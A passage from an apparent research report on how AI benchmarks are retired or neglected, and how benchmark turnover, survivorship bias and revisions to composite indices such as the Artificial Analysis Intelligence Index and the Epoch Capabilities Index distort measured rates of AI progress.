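They set no numerical thresholds and expect precedents to build up, as in case law. The list doesn't include the cost of running a test or an outdated leaderboard. Both are reasons scores stop appearing, but they don't make a benchmark invalid.

The process has three steps. The developers first assess whether the benchmark is still sound. They then publish a report giving the reasons for retirement, a timetable, any replacement and advice on interpreting past scores. Finally, they notify users. Partial retirement would remove or repair the faulty questions and keep the rest. If the developers have moved on or refuse, a government agency or industry body could retire the benchmark, subject to appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European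 Union's AI Office could keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their documentation.

No regulator or benchmark maintainer appears to have adopted the framework. The paper's two sample reports, on SWE-bench and its smaller version SWE-bench Lite, describe real flaws, but the decisions in them are invented. Some recent exits have still followed parts of the process. Epoch AI numbered the new version of FrontierMath, published a dated list of changes and kept the old version available. OpenAI explained why it was leaving SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it didn't say how to adjust older scores.

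San Joaquin and colleagues worry mainly about benchmarks that stay in use too long, since companies gain little from retiring a test that makes their models look good. Deveci and Ataman found companies dropping tests once their scores were high. Both can be true because a test can disappear from new model announcements while researchers and regulators still cite it. Akhtar and colleagues warn that regulators often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale. They want an index that tracks saturation continuously, but in June 2026 they still described it as a future vision. The index would depend on the quality of public leaderboards.

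## What happens to benchmarks on which little progress is made?

A neglected benchmark stops receiving new results before it is saturated. Slow progress is a likely cause, but researchers also abandon tests that are awkward to run, and many tests never attract users. The reason matters for trend datasets, because neglect makes progress look faster than it was only if benchmarks with slow progress are more likely than others to disappear.

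### A census of 3,765 benchmarks

The fullest count of how benchmarks fare is now dated, because its data ended no later than July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,318 language benchmarks and 2,447 computer vision benchmarks from the website Papers with Code. As mentioned earlier, only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Even in 2020, the busiest year, just 432 language benchmarks and 1,100 vision benchmarks received any new result.

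To study how records rose over time, Ott and colleagues kept only curves with at least five successive records spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. Some had more than one metric, so they supplied 1,079 curves, which a clustering algorithm sorted by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
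| Flat stretch, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

Scores on ImageNet grew steadily. Scores on UCF101, in which models recognise actions in video clips, reached a plateau, while those on PROTEINS, in which models classify proteins, stayed flat before jumping. Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a plateau, all of which produce the same curve: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the test's ceiling.

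A test whose first result nobody ever beat has only one record, so it could not enter the sample. The benchmarks with a flat stretch in their curves are in the sample because their scores later moved. The census therefore has its own survivorship bias, and the last row of the table should not be read as a 22% chance that a flat benchmark will eventually jump. The tests with the least progress are among the 3,111 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues could not classify.

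Nor do the shapes indicate how much progress there was. For their maps of progress, Ott and colleagues expressed each improvement as a share of the whole rise:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first result)

These shares always add up to 100%. If the record climbs from 50% to 51% on one benchmark and from 20% to 90% on another, each in four equal steps, every step on both counts as 25%. The first would look like a case of steady growth, although models had barely improved on it.

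### How benchmarks gain and lose attention

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) divides a benchmark's life into stages. After its introduction, a benchmark either gains traction or fizzles out. Early popularity tends to bring more popularity, which the paper compares to a post going viral on social media. A benchmark that gains traction enters an active period in which any new record attracts interest. It matures when researchers consider the task solved or can no longer make meaningful progress, and someone may then publish a harder or corrected version. Solved and stuck benchmarks end up in the same stage, so it is hard to infer from a benchmark's disuse how well models do on it.

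According to Dehghani and colleagues, benchmarks fall out of use when their area is already crowded or when they are inconvenient to use. One influential paper can also make a little-used benchmark popular. For example, a 2016 test of whether models match verbs to their subjects gained users after researchers used it to show what an older kind of neural network could do better than the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

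Peer review adds to the concentration. Reviewers often object that a paper lacks results on some well-known benchmark, so researchers learn to choose well-known ones. Dehghani and colleagues looked at papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them used GLUE. This fits their account but doesn't prove that reviewers were responsible, because the papers may also have been cited so often because they did well on GLUE.

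Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 rarely used ones, all with first results in 2018. The popular datasets had results from a median of 14 papers, and the unpopular ones from a median of two. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with 20%. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The comparison did not include how fast scores rose, so it can't show whether slow progress drove researchers away.

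Researchers and developers seem to keep using benchmarks after flaws are found in them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's model announcements came after the report, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). In research on graphs, which are networks of linked items, old datasets with known problems are still gaining users, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026).

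Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks from announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release, and 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer. The most common, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, and it appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench were the next most common. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

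A single appearance doesn't mean that a benchmark failed to show progress. About 28% of the 231 benchmarks came out during 2025, so some had little time to spread. A developer that reported its own models' scores had also made, or helped make, 36 of the 231, about half of them from 2025, and rivals may have had commercial reasons to avoid those. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release and may contain further scores. Their data covered only one year, so they could not track which benchmarks developers later abandoned.

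### Results that nobody collected

Some benchmarks look neglected because the compiler of a dataset missed the results. Ott and colleagues checked how complete Papers with Code was, using 20 of its datasets chosen at random. They sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited those datasets and found 14 that reported a new record, which suggests about 291 such papers in total. Papers with Code had records from only 95, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on just 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half. A benchmark that seems stalled on Papers with Code may therefore have newer records in papers the site didn't cover.

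Researchers miss each other's results too. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that papers regularly give a score for a rival method when a better one has already been published. In 57.3% of the papers with results on a dataset called Cornell, the best known score for a basic neural network is higher than that of every more elaborate method in the paper. Someone compiling progress data who relied on one of those papers would record less progress than researchers had already made.

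Collecting results became even harder when Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The site started in 2018 as a community project and joined Meta's AI group a year later with an assurance that it would stay neutral, open and free. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the lost information as not fully recoverable, partly because outsiders had contributed many of the entries. CodeSOTA counts 9,327 leaderboards that went offline. Much of the content survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which includes the old results tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. But the archive is static, as Coursera points out, so benchmarks that people still use can look abandoned there.

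Nothing has fully replaced the site. Its old address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face also has leaderboards, but López-Moreno and colleagues explain that they list only models that are publicly available on the company's platform and work with its evaluation tools. This excludes closed models, which include most of the best ones. In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee launched a revival under the old name that looks independent of the company. It had about 3,000 results after a week, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026). The first additions were mostly well-known models and papers that had set records, so for now the new site is a poor place to look for benchmarks on which nobody has made progress.

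### What dropping slow benchmarks does to the average

Suppose a dataset has 100 benchmarks. Scores rise by 30 points a year on 40 of them and by 3 points a year on the other 60. The average gain is

(40 × 30 + 60 × 3) / 100 = 13.8 points a year

If developers stop reporting the 60 slow benchmarks, the average gain on the rest is 30 points a year, more than twice the true average. The median rises from 3 points to 30. Dropping only some of the slow benchmarks would still distort the average considerably.

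| Slow benchmarks still in the data | Average gain (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 13.8 |
| 30 | 18.4 |
| 15 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 26.5 |
| 0 | 30.0 |

The size of the error depends on which benchmarks leave the dataset and when. If half of the fast ones and half of the slow ones left, the average would still be 13.8. If 20 of the fast benchmarks left because models had mastered them and all the slow ones stayed, the average would fall to 9.75. If all 60 slow benchmarks left after the first year, the average would rise from 13.8 in that year to 30 in the next, although models would be improving no faster than before.

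Dropping tests can also change which model seems best. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the averages using only four tasks at a time. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first at least once.

### Flat, solved or never tried

In the example, the 60 missing benchmarks are slow by assumption, but the compiler of a real dataset knows only that new results have stopped. Models may still be failing the test, or they may have mastered it without anyone publishing the scores. Or nobody may have tried a recent model on it, in which case scores could be flat or could have risen a great deal. If scores on the 60 missing benchmarks had risen by 30 points a year, the average of 30 would be correct, and adding 60 flat lines would create an error. Reporting a range of possible averages is therefore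 safer than making a single guess.

The last published score gives some indication of a benchmark's state. A benchmark whose last record was 97% was probably saturated. But one with no new results since 2021, when the record was 30%, could be in any of these states, because the models that set the record were much weaker than today's. This makes it hard to judge BIG-Bench, the collection of hundreds of tasks that Akhtar and colleagues left out for lack of recent results, as well as ActivityNet and EgoSchema, the two older video tests that Deveci and Ataman counted as unsolved.

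No published study appears to have run recent models on a random sample of neglected benchmarks, which would settle the matter. The closest is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for which researchers gathered the scores of more than 50 models on mostly well-known tests. The tests included BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and IMDB, in which models judge whether a film review is positive. Both were saturated, as were the parts of the safety benchmark DecodingTrust that test for gender and racial stereotypes. The researchers excluded all of these from their main analysis.

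A lack of newly announced scores on BoolQ and IMDB doesn't mean that models have stopped improving on them. But both tests were once popular, and models did well on them before developers stopped using them. A lack of new scores might mean something different for a test that researchers abandoned when models scored 30%.

Many AI safety benchmarks are probably neglected. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 of them, puts only seven in its "Popular" tier and lists 137 code repositories and 96 datasets as stale. Staleness is weaker evidence of neglect than low popularity, because people can use a finished benchmark for years without anyone editing its files.

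### ARC-AGI, a benchmark that was flat for years

Each task in ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles mentioned earlier, has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried ARC-AGI's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of them. The record did not improve until 2023, when a team called MindsAI reached 33%. By November 2024 the team had reached 55.5%.

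If a dataset's compiler had dropped every benchmark that went two years without a new record, ARC-AGI would have left the dataset in 2022. This would have made AI progress look faster by hiding the slow years, and then slower by hiding the jump in 2024. ARC-AGI's record rose by 35.5 points over the whole period, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came after the 2023 competition.

ARC survived partly because people kept offering prizes. Competitions were held in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and another in 2024 offered more than $1 million. Until the 2024 competition, ARC had a small group of devoted followers, but most people in AI "barely knew of or paid attention to" it, according to Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). That competition drew 1,430 teams, compared with 913 in 2020.

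The organisers instead saw the flat line as a sign of a wider stall. When ARC Prize (2024) announced the competition in June 2024, it wrote that progress on the benchmark was slowing and that progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn new skills as people do, had stalled. Chollet and colleagues later made the same argument about the period from 2020 to early 2024. They thought models had become larger and memorised more, but had not become better at unfamiliar problems.

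Scores from language models that were simply given the tasks partly support this reading. The first three scores below come from Chollet and colleagues, and the last from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-3 was tested on the public tasks, and the others on a "semi-private" set that is unpublished but has been shown to commercial models.

| Model | Score on the first ARC-AGI |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 5% |
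| o1-preview | 18% |
| o3, medium setting | 53% |

Between GPT-4o and o3, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and solving the puzzles seems to require this. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) notes in *ARC-AGI-3* that models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version of the benchmark in March 2026.

But lack of effort also explains part of the flat line. The 2020 winner was a program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations, without using a language model. Chollet and colleagues report that a later entry using the same general approach reached 40%, and that combining all the 2020 entries would have given 49%. The methods of 2020 could therefore have produced a far higher record than the 20% on the chart. Soon after the 2024 prize was announced, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also raised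 GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% by having it write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping the ones that worked on the examples, although this took far more computing power than the main competition allowed.

Two of the three reasons Ott and colleagues give for a plateau applied here. Models of the time were bad at the puzzles, and few people were looking for ways to overcome that. The third reason, a ceiling on performance, did not apply, since people could solve nearly all the tasks.

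Attention may also have inflated the later scores. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' training data came to include many ARC-like puzzles, by accident or by design. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Models can get better at a type of puzzle by practising on millions of similar ones, but developers have little reason to generate those puzzles for a test that gets little attention. If someone ran today's models on a neglected benchmark, its scores might therefore have risen less than those on a famous one that requires the same skills.

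## Can turnover alone make progress look steady?

Turnover can hide a change in the pace of progress, but only if newer tests become narrower or wider to match the change, or if tests on which scores rise slowly disappear. It can't keep scores rising once models stop improving. No published simulation appears to isolate the effect of replacing benchmarks on a simple average of scores. Ho and colleagues used synthetic data, but they were checking their own index. The case that turnover misleads people therefore rests on toy models and verbal arguments.

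### Three worlds with the same chart

Imagine a compiler who adds each benchmark when the best model scores 10% on it and drops it when the best model reaches 90%. On the score curve introduced earlier, that climb takes about 4.4/a units of capability, where a is the benchmark's slope. If capability grows by g units a year, then

years in the dataset = 4.4 / (a × g)

The result depends only on the product of slope and growth, so slow growth on steep benchmarks looks the same as fast growth on shallow ones. The table compares three hypothetical scenarios.

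| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth (units a year) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Slope of each benchmark | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Units of capability from 10% to 90% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Years in the dataset | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average gain (points a year) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In all three worlds, the best score is 10% when the benchmark enters the dataset, 25% after six months, 50% after a year, 75% after eighteen months and 90% after two years. Plotting these scores would give three identical charts, although capability grows four times as fast in World C as in World B.

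The average of the tracked scores is even less informative. Suppose the dataset always has four benchmarks, and every six months a new one replaces the one with the highest score. Just after a swap, the scores are 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, which average 40%. Six months later the average has risen to 60%. The compiler then swaps the benchmark at 90% for a new one at 10%, and the average falls back to 40%. With 24 benchmarks and a swap every month, the average would stay between about 48% and 52%, because the entry and exit rules keep it there whatever the rate of growth.

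To say that progress is faster in one world than in another, we need a unit of capability that means the same thing in both. Ho and colleagues point out that their model has no such unit. If you halve every capability and difficulty and double every slope, it predicts the same scores. The fourfold difference is real only if something connects the worlds, such as a test used in all of them. A test with a slope of 2.2 would go from 10% to 90% in two years in World A, four years in World B and one year in World C.

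### When a slowdown would show

If growth in World A falls from 1 unit a year to 0.5, the effect on the chart depends on what kind of benchmarks people build afterwards.

| Change in World A | Years in the dataset | Average gain (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth halves, new slopes double | 2.0 | 40 |
| Growth halves, new slopes rise by half | 2.7 | 30 |
| Growth halves, slopes stay the same | 4.0 | 20 |
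| Growth stops | No limit | 0 |

As long as growth continues, the average tracked score eventually settles near 50% again. If slopes stay at 2.2, the chart still shows the slowdown, because benchmarks last twice as long and gain half as many points a year. Doubled slopes would hide it, and a compiler could also hide it by dropping the slowest benchmarks, as in the earlier example with 100 benchmarks.

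Even if all new benchmarks were twice as steep, a sudden slowdown would be visible for a while, because the benchmarks already in the dataset would keep their old slopes. A benchmark that had reached 50% when growth halved would need two more years to reach 90%, instead of one. One that had just entered would need four years instead of two. Meanwhile, scores on newer benchmarks would rise at the old pace. A compiler might conclude that the older tests were outdated and drop them, which would remove the clearest evidence of the slowdown.

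A gradual slowdown is easier to miss. Suppose growth falls by 10% a year while the slopes of new benchmarks rise by about 11% a year. After six and a half years growth has halved, but new benchmarks still saturate in about two and a quarter years, just as the first ones did.

Changes in test difficulty can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose growth and slopes stay as they were in World A, but test-makers start releasing harder tests, which enter the dataset when the best model scores 1% instead of 10%. Each test now stays in the dataset for about 3.1 years, because the best score takes 1.1 years to rise from 1% to 10%. The average gain falls from 40 points a year to 29. The launch scores of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam differ by at least as much as the starting scores in this example.

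If models stopped improving, scores on new benchmarks would start at 10% and stay there. Contamination could still raise scores on public tests, but much less on new or private ones. So the long succession of saturated benchmarks since GLUE is good evidence that models have kept improving, but much weaker evidence about whether they improved at a constant rate.

### Why tests might change with the models

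This matters mainly if the slopes of new tests are connected to how fast models are improving. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argues that they are. People design and choose benchmarks to distinguish current and near-future frontier models, it says, so the benchmarks depend partly on what they measure. The line on a chart can stay straight if models slow down while new tests are only slightly harder and cover ever narrower ranges, or if models speed up while tests cover wider ranges. The essay makes this point about the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it also applies to simple averages.

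The essay uses model rankings to illustrate the general problem. In its example, every other company has given up and one company has a much better model ready. Releasing that model in one go would move the top of the ranking up by one place, while releasing 100 small upgrades on the way to it would move the top up by 100 places. Progress measured by rank would look far faster in the second case, although the company ends up with the same model on the same date.

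Benchmark slopes could change with the pace of progress without anyone intending it. Suppose a new frontier model comes out every six months. In World A, successive models are half a unit of capability apart, and a benchmark with a slope of 2.2 separates them by up to 27 points. If growth halves, that gap shrinks to at most 14 points, which gives a compiler who wants to tell the newest models apart a reason to look for steeper tests. Doubling the slope restores both the 27-point gap and the old rate of gain, so the chart no longer shows the slowdown.

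When models improve quickly, test-makers have a reason to build wide tests, because hard tests are expensive to build and wide ones last longer than narrow ones. But such incentives aren't precise enough to make slopes rise by exactly as much as growth falls. A partial offset seems more likely, such as the one in the table where a 50% slowdown looks like a 25% slowdown.

Removing the questions that the best models always get right makes scores on a test rise more steeply. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions, for its Intelligence Index. The new version counts only 40 of the questions and excludes 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models always solve the other 30, they would score about 84% and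 78% on the full set, and the exclusion would have widened the gap between them from 6 points to 11. Future gains on the remaining questions will also look 75% larger than on the full set.

All-or-nothing scoring can have a similar effect. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf, which tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. It has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. Suppose each task has 13 criteria, the model's chance of meeting each one follows the usual score curve, and the results are independent. The share of tasks passed then rises from 10% to 90% over a range of capability about 28% narrower than the share of criteria met needs for the same rise. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because a model that misreads a document will probably fail several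 criteria at once.

### A composite index that keeps changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, and its contents change quickly. AIME 2025 replaced an earlier year's competition in August 2025 and was gone by January 2026. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released that month, also dropped LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. Tests of professional work, factual recall and physics research replaced them. By the end of October, none of the ten tests in version 4.0 was still in the index in its original form, according to Artificial Analysis's version history.

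GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 at its launch with a score of 51. The table shows what happened to the top score in later revisions.

| Version (2026) | Removed | Added | Top score before | Top score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June 16) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, GDPval-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 | 64.9 (Claude Fable 5) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 4.1.1 (August 6) | None | None | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 63 (Claude Opus 5) |
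| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| 5.0 (October 27) | GDPval-AA v2, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | 53 in September (GPT-6 Astra, tied) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

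Many of the new tests involve long practical tasks. In the versions of Terminal-Bench, for example, AI agents work through a computer's text-only command line, and in AA-Briefcase they work on assignments from weeks-long business projects.

Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on June 9, 2026. A week later the same model scored 60, because the company had replaced three tests with harder or revised versions and removed IFBench, an instruction-following test it considered saturated. In August, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade answers and updated one dataset. Scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more reliable grading. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 61 at its release in July, scored 63 after the update.

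The largest drop came in September. On September 1, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. After two revisions of the index, the score was 53. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also fell by 12 to 14 points, and the four models stayed in the same order. The switch to a new version of Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%, accounts for about four points of Claude Fable 5.1's fall. Artificial Analysis reported that the model scored 91.4% on version 2.1, which had been in the index for only three months, and 52.0% on version 4.0.

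A revision can raise scores even when it adds hard tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5.0. One likely reason is that Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which the model had scored 33%. Moving five percentage points of weight from that test to Terminal-Bench-Science, on which it scored 63%, would raise its overall score by about 1.5 points.

The top score rose by about 14 points on version 4.0, by one on version 4.1 and by three on version 4.1.1. A plot of only the top scores at the launches of versions 4.0 and 4.3 would look like a stall, with a rise from 51 to 53 in about eight months. The gains within each version can't be added up, because a point doesn't mean the same thing in each one. But they show the same sawtooth pattern as the four-benchmark example, in which scores climb between swaps and fall when new tests arrive.

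The timing of drops in the index is partly a business decision. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches. It then brought some changes forward because models were improving so quickly. If it had made the same changes in July, the record of 66 would never have appeared on a chart.

The company can also rescale a test without replacing it. Like WebDev Arena, AA-Briefcase produces ratings with no maximum. Artificial Analysis converts each rating to an index score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the leading rating of 1,812 in October counted as about 66%. Its methodology allows it to change the 500 and the 2,000 as models improve, to keep the differences between them visible in the index. If it divided by 3,000 instead, the same rating would count as about 44%.

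### Did the new tests make the index steeper?

Changes in the top score show how revisions shift the level of the index. Comparing the same model at different effort settings, which control how much computation it uses on a task, can show whether revisions also changed how fast the index would rise. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points higher at its maximum setting than at its lowest on version 4.3, and 29 points higher on version 5.0. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap doubled from 10 points to 20.

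Each comparison uses one model at the same two settings, so the bigger differences must come from changes to the index. If newer models improve much as these models do with more effort, scores will rise faster on version 5.0 than they would have on version 4.3, even if the pace of progress stays the same. That assumption may be wrong, because extra effort might help especially with the long tasks that version 5.0 emphasises. We also can't work out the slopes of individual tests from these differences. Scores also spread out when a compiler replaces nearly saturated tests with tests on which models score in the middle of the range.

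The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one that people can download and run themselves, widened too. Artificial Analysis put it at 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 points on version 5.0, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although its weights had not yet been released. A reader who missed the change of version might think that open models had suddenly fallen far behind. Two of the new tests were especially hard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

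Changing the weights can also change how fast an index rises. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index devoted to agent tasks from 25% to 34%. Suppose scores on agent tasks were rising by 20 points a year and all other scores by 5 points. The index would have risen by 8.75 points a year with the old weights and by 10.1 with the new ones. That would look like a 15% acceleration, although models were improving at each kind of task as fast as before.

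People who use the index have begun to allow for these breaks. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes the scores in an online gallery of models, keeps a separate record for each version. A model without a published score on version 5.0 gets "N/A" for that version, even if it had a score on the previous one. Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, which it says tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

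### Scores without natural units

Keeping the list of tests fixed would remove the sawtooth, but some critics think a more basic problem would remain, because benchmark scores have no natural units. Unlike a metre, which is the same length anywhere on a ruler, a percentage point can represent more or less improvement depending on which tasks the test-makers happened to include.

Two hypothetical tests have 100 tasks each. The first has 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard tasks. The second has 20 easy, 20 medium and 60 hard. Three models come out a year apart. The first model can do only the easy tasks, the second can also do the medium ones, and the third can do everything.

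| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first test | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Score on the second test | 20% | 40% | 100% |

On the first test, progress slows from 60 points in one year to 20 in the next, while on the second it accelerates from 20 points to 60. Both tests rank the models correctly and score them accurately. The trends differ only because one test-maker wrote more medium tasks and the other wrote more hard ones.

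The EA Forum essay makes a similar point with a maths test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first person is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The essay separates two steps in such a judgement: from the score to the ability the test is meant to measure, and from that ability to whatever we care about. We can rank people or models even if the connection at either step is loose, but to judge how much better one is than another, we need both connections to be almost exact.

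Some measures have natural units, such as the time a task takes or the chance of winning a game, but these may not be the units we want. A computer that answers twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. The essay suggests that economic measures may be the least bad option because they are closer to what people care about. For example, everyone would understand why a doubling of unemployment mattered.

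Price-based measures of progress can still depend on which benchmarks are included. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for AI services with 4,605 benchmark scores and estimates that the price of a given quality of AI was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions. But it changed the estimated distances between models, and the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure.

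Zhu's comparison of two lists of benchmarks over the same period doesn't measure turnover, but it shows that a list can be reliable for ranking models and unreliable for measuring how fast they improve. An index that keeps models in the same order after a revision, as the Artificial Analysis index did for four leading models in September, may still give a different rate of progress.

The lack of natural units also makes the three worlds harder to interpret. Without a common unit of capability, we can't say whether models slowed down or tests became steeper unless the same tests were in use before and after. The essay accepts that people can still often tell which of two differences is larger without being able to measure either. For example, almost everyone would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, people could recognise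 a near-complete halt in AI progress on almost any reasonable scale, but a 20% slowdown on one scale might be a 20% acceleration on another.

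## Do indices that join benchmarks together remove the problem?

Indices that join benchmarks together remove part of the problem. They place many benchmarks on one capability scale, using results from models tested on several of them. They can adjust for new tests being harder, or for scores on them rising faster with capability, so they avoid the repeated drops and rises that replacing tests causes in a simple average. But they work only if enough models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, and distances on the scale depend on an assumed curve relating capability to score. They also can't correct for the absence of benchmarks that never entered the data.

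The best-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues, three of them at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, developed its method. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI called the index "saturation-proof" and promised comparisons between models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

### How the fit works

Ho and colleagues began with a table of scores that had a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each model has one unknown, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its slope a. Given a guess for all of these, the score curve introduced earlier predicts a score for every cell of the table. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to make

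Σ (actual score − predicted score)²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over every cell that has a score. A small penalty discourages extreme estimates. This is the least-squares method, and it takes a few seconds.

Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, because the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In WinoGrande, models work out which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Using a different benchmark for this made little difference to the results.

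The fit uses no release dates or computing power figures, so Epoch AI can argue that any trend in the results comes from the scores and not from an assumption about how fast AI improves. On this scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### A worked example with two tests

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the difficulty and slope of a new test are unknown. Four models have scores on at least one of the tests.

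| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | – | 88% | 3 |

Turning the score curve around gives the capability that matches a score:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

On the old test, this puts P at 0, Q at 1 and R at 2. R scored 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is also 2. Q is one unit less capable and scored 12%, so the slope must be 2. With that difficulty and slope, S's score of 88% on the new test gives a capability of 2 + 2/2 = 3. P and S are therefore three units apart, although they have no test in common.

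R beat Q by 15 points on the old test and by 38 points on the new one. A chart of raw scores would show faster progress after the switch, but on the index the gap is one unit with either test. The index could therefore reveal the slowdown described in the previous section, in which growth halved while new tests became twice as steep.

One shared model would not have been enough. If only Q had taken both tests, its 12% would fit a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2 as well as it would fit a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. S would be at 3 in the first case and at 5 in the second.

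### The data in 2025 and now

Ho and colleagues' real table had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of its cells. That was about five scores for each of the 253 unknowns they had to estimate. Their main analysis used data from 2023 onward because earlier results were sparse.

| | 2025 paper | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 179 | 264 |
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
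| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian model |
| What fixes the scale | WinoGrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |

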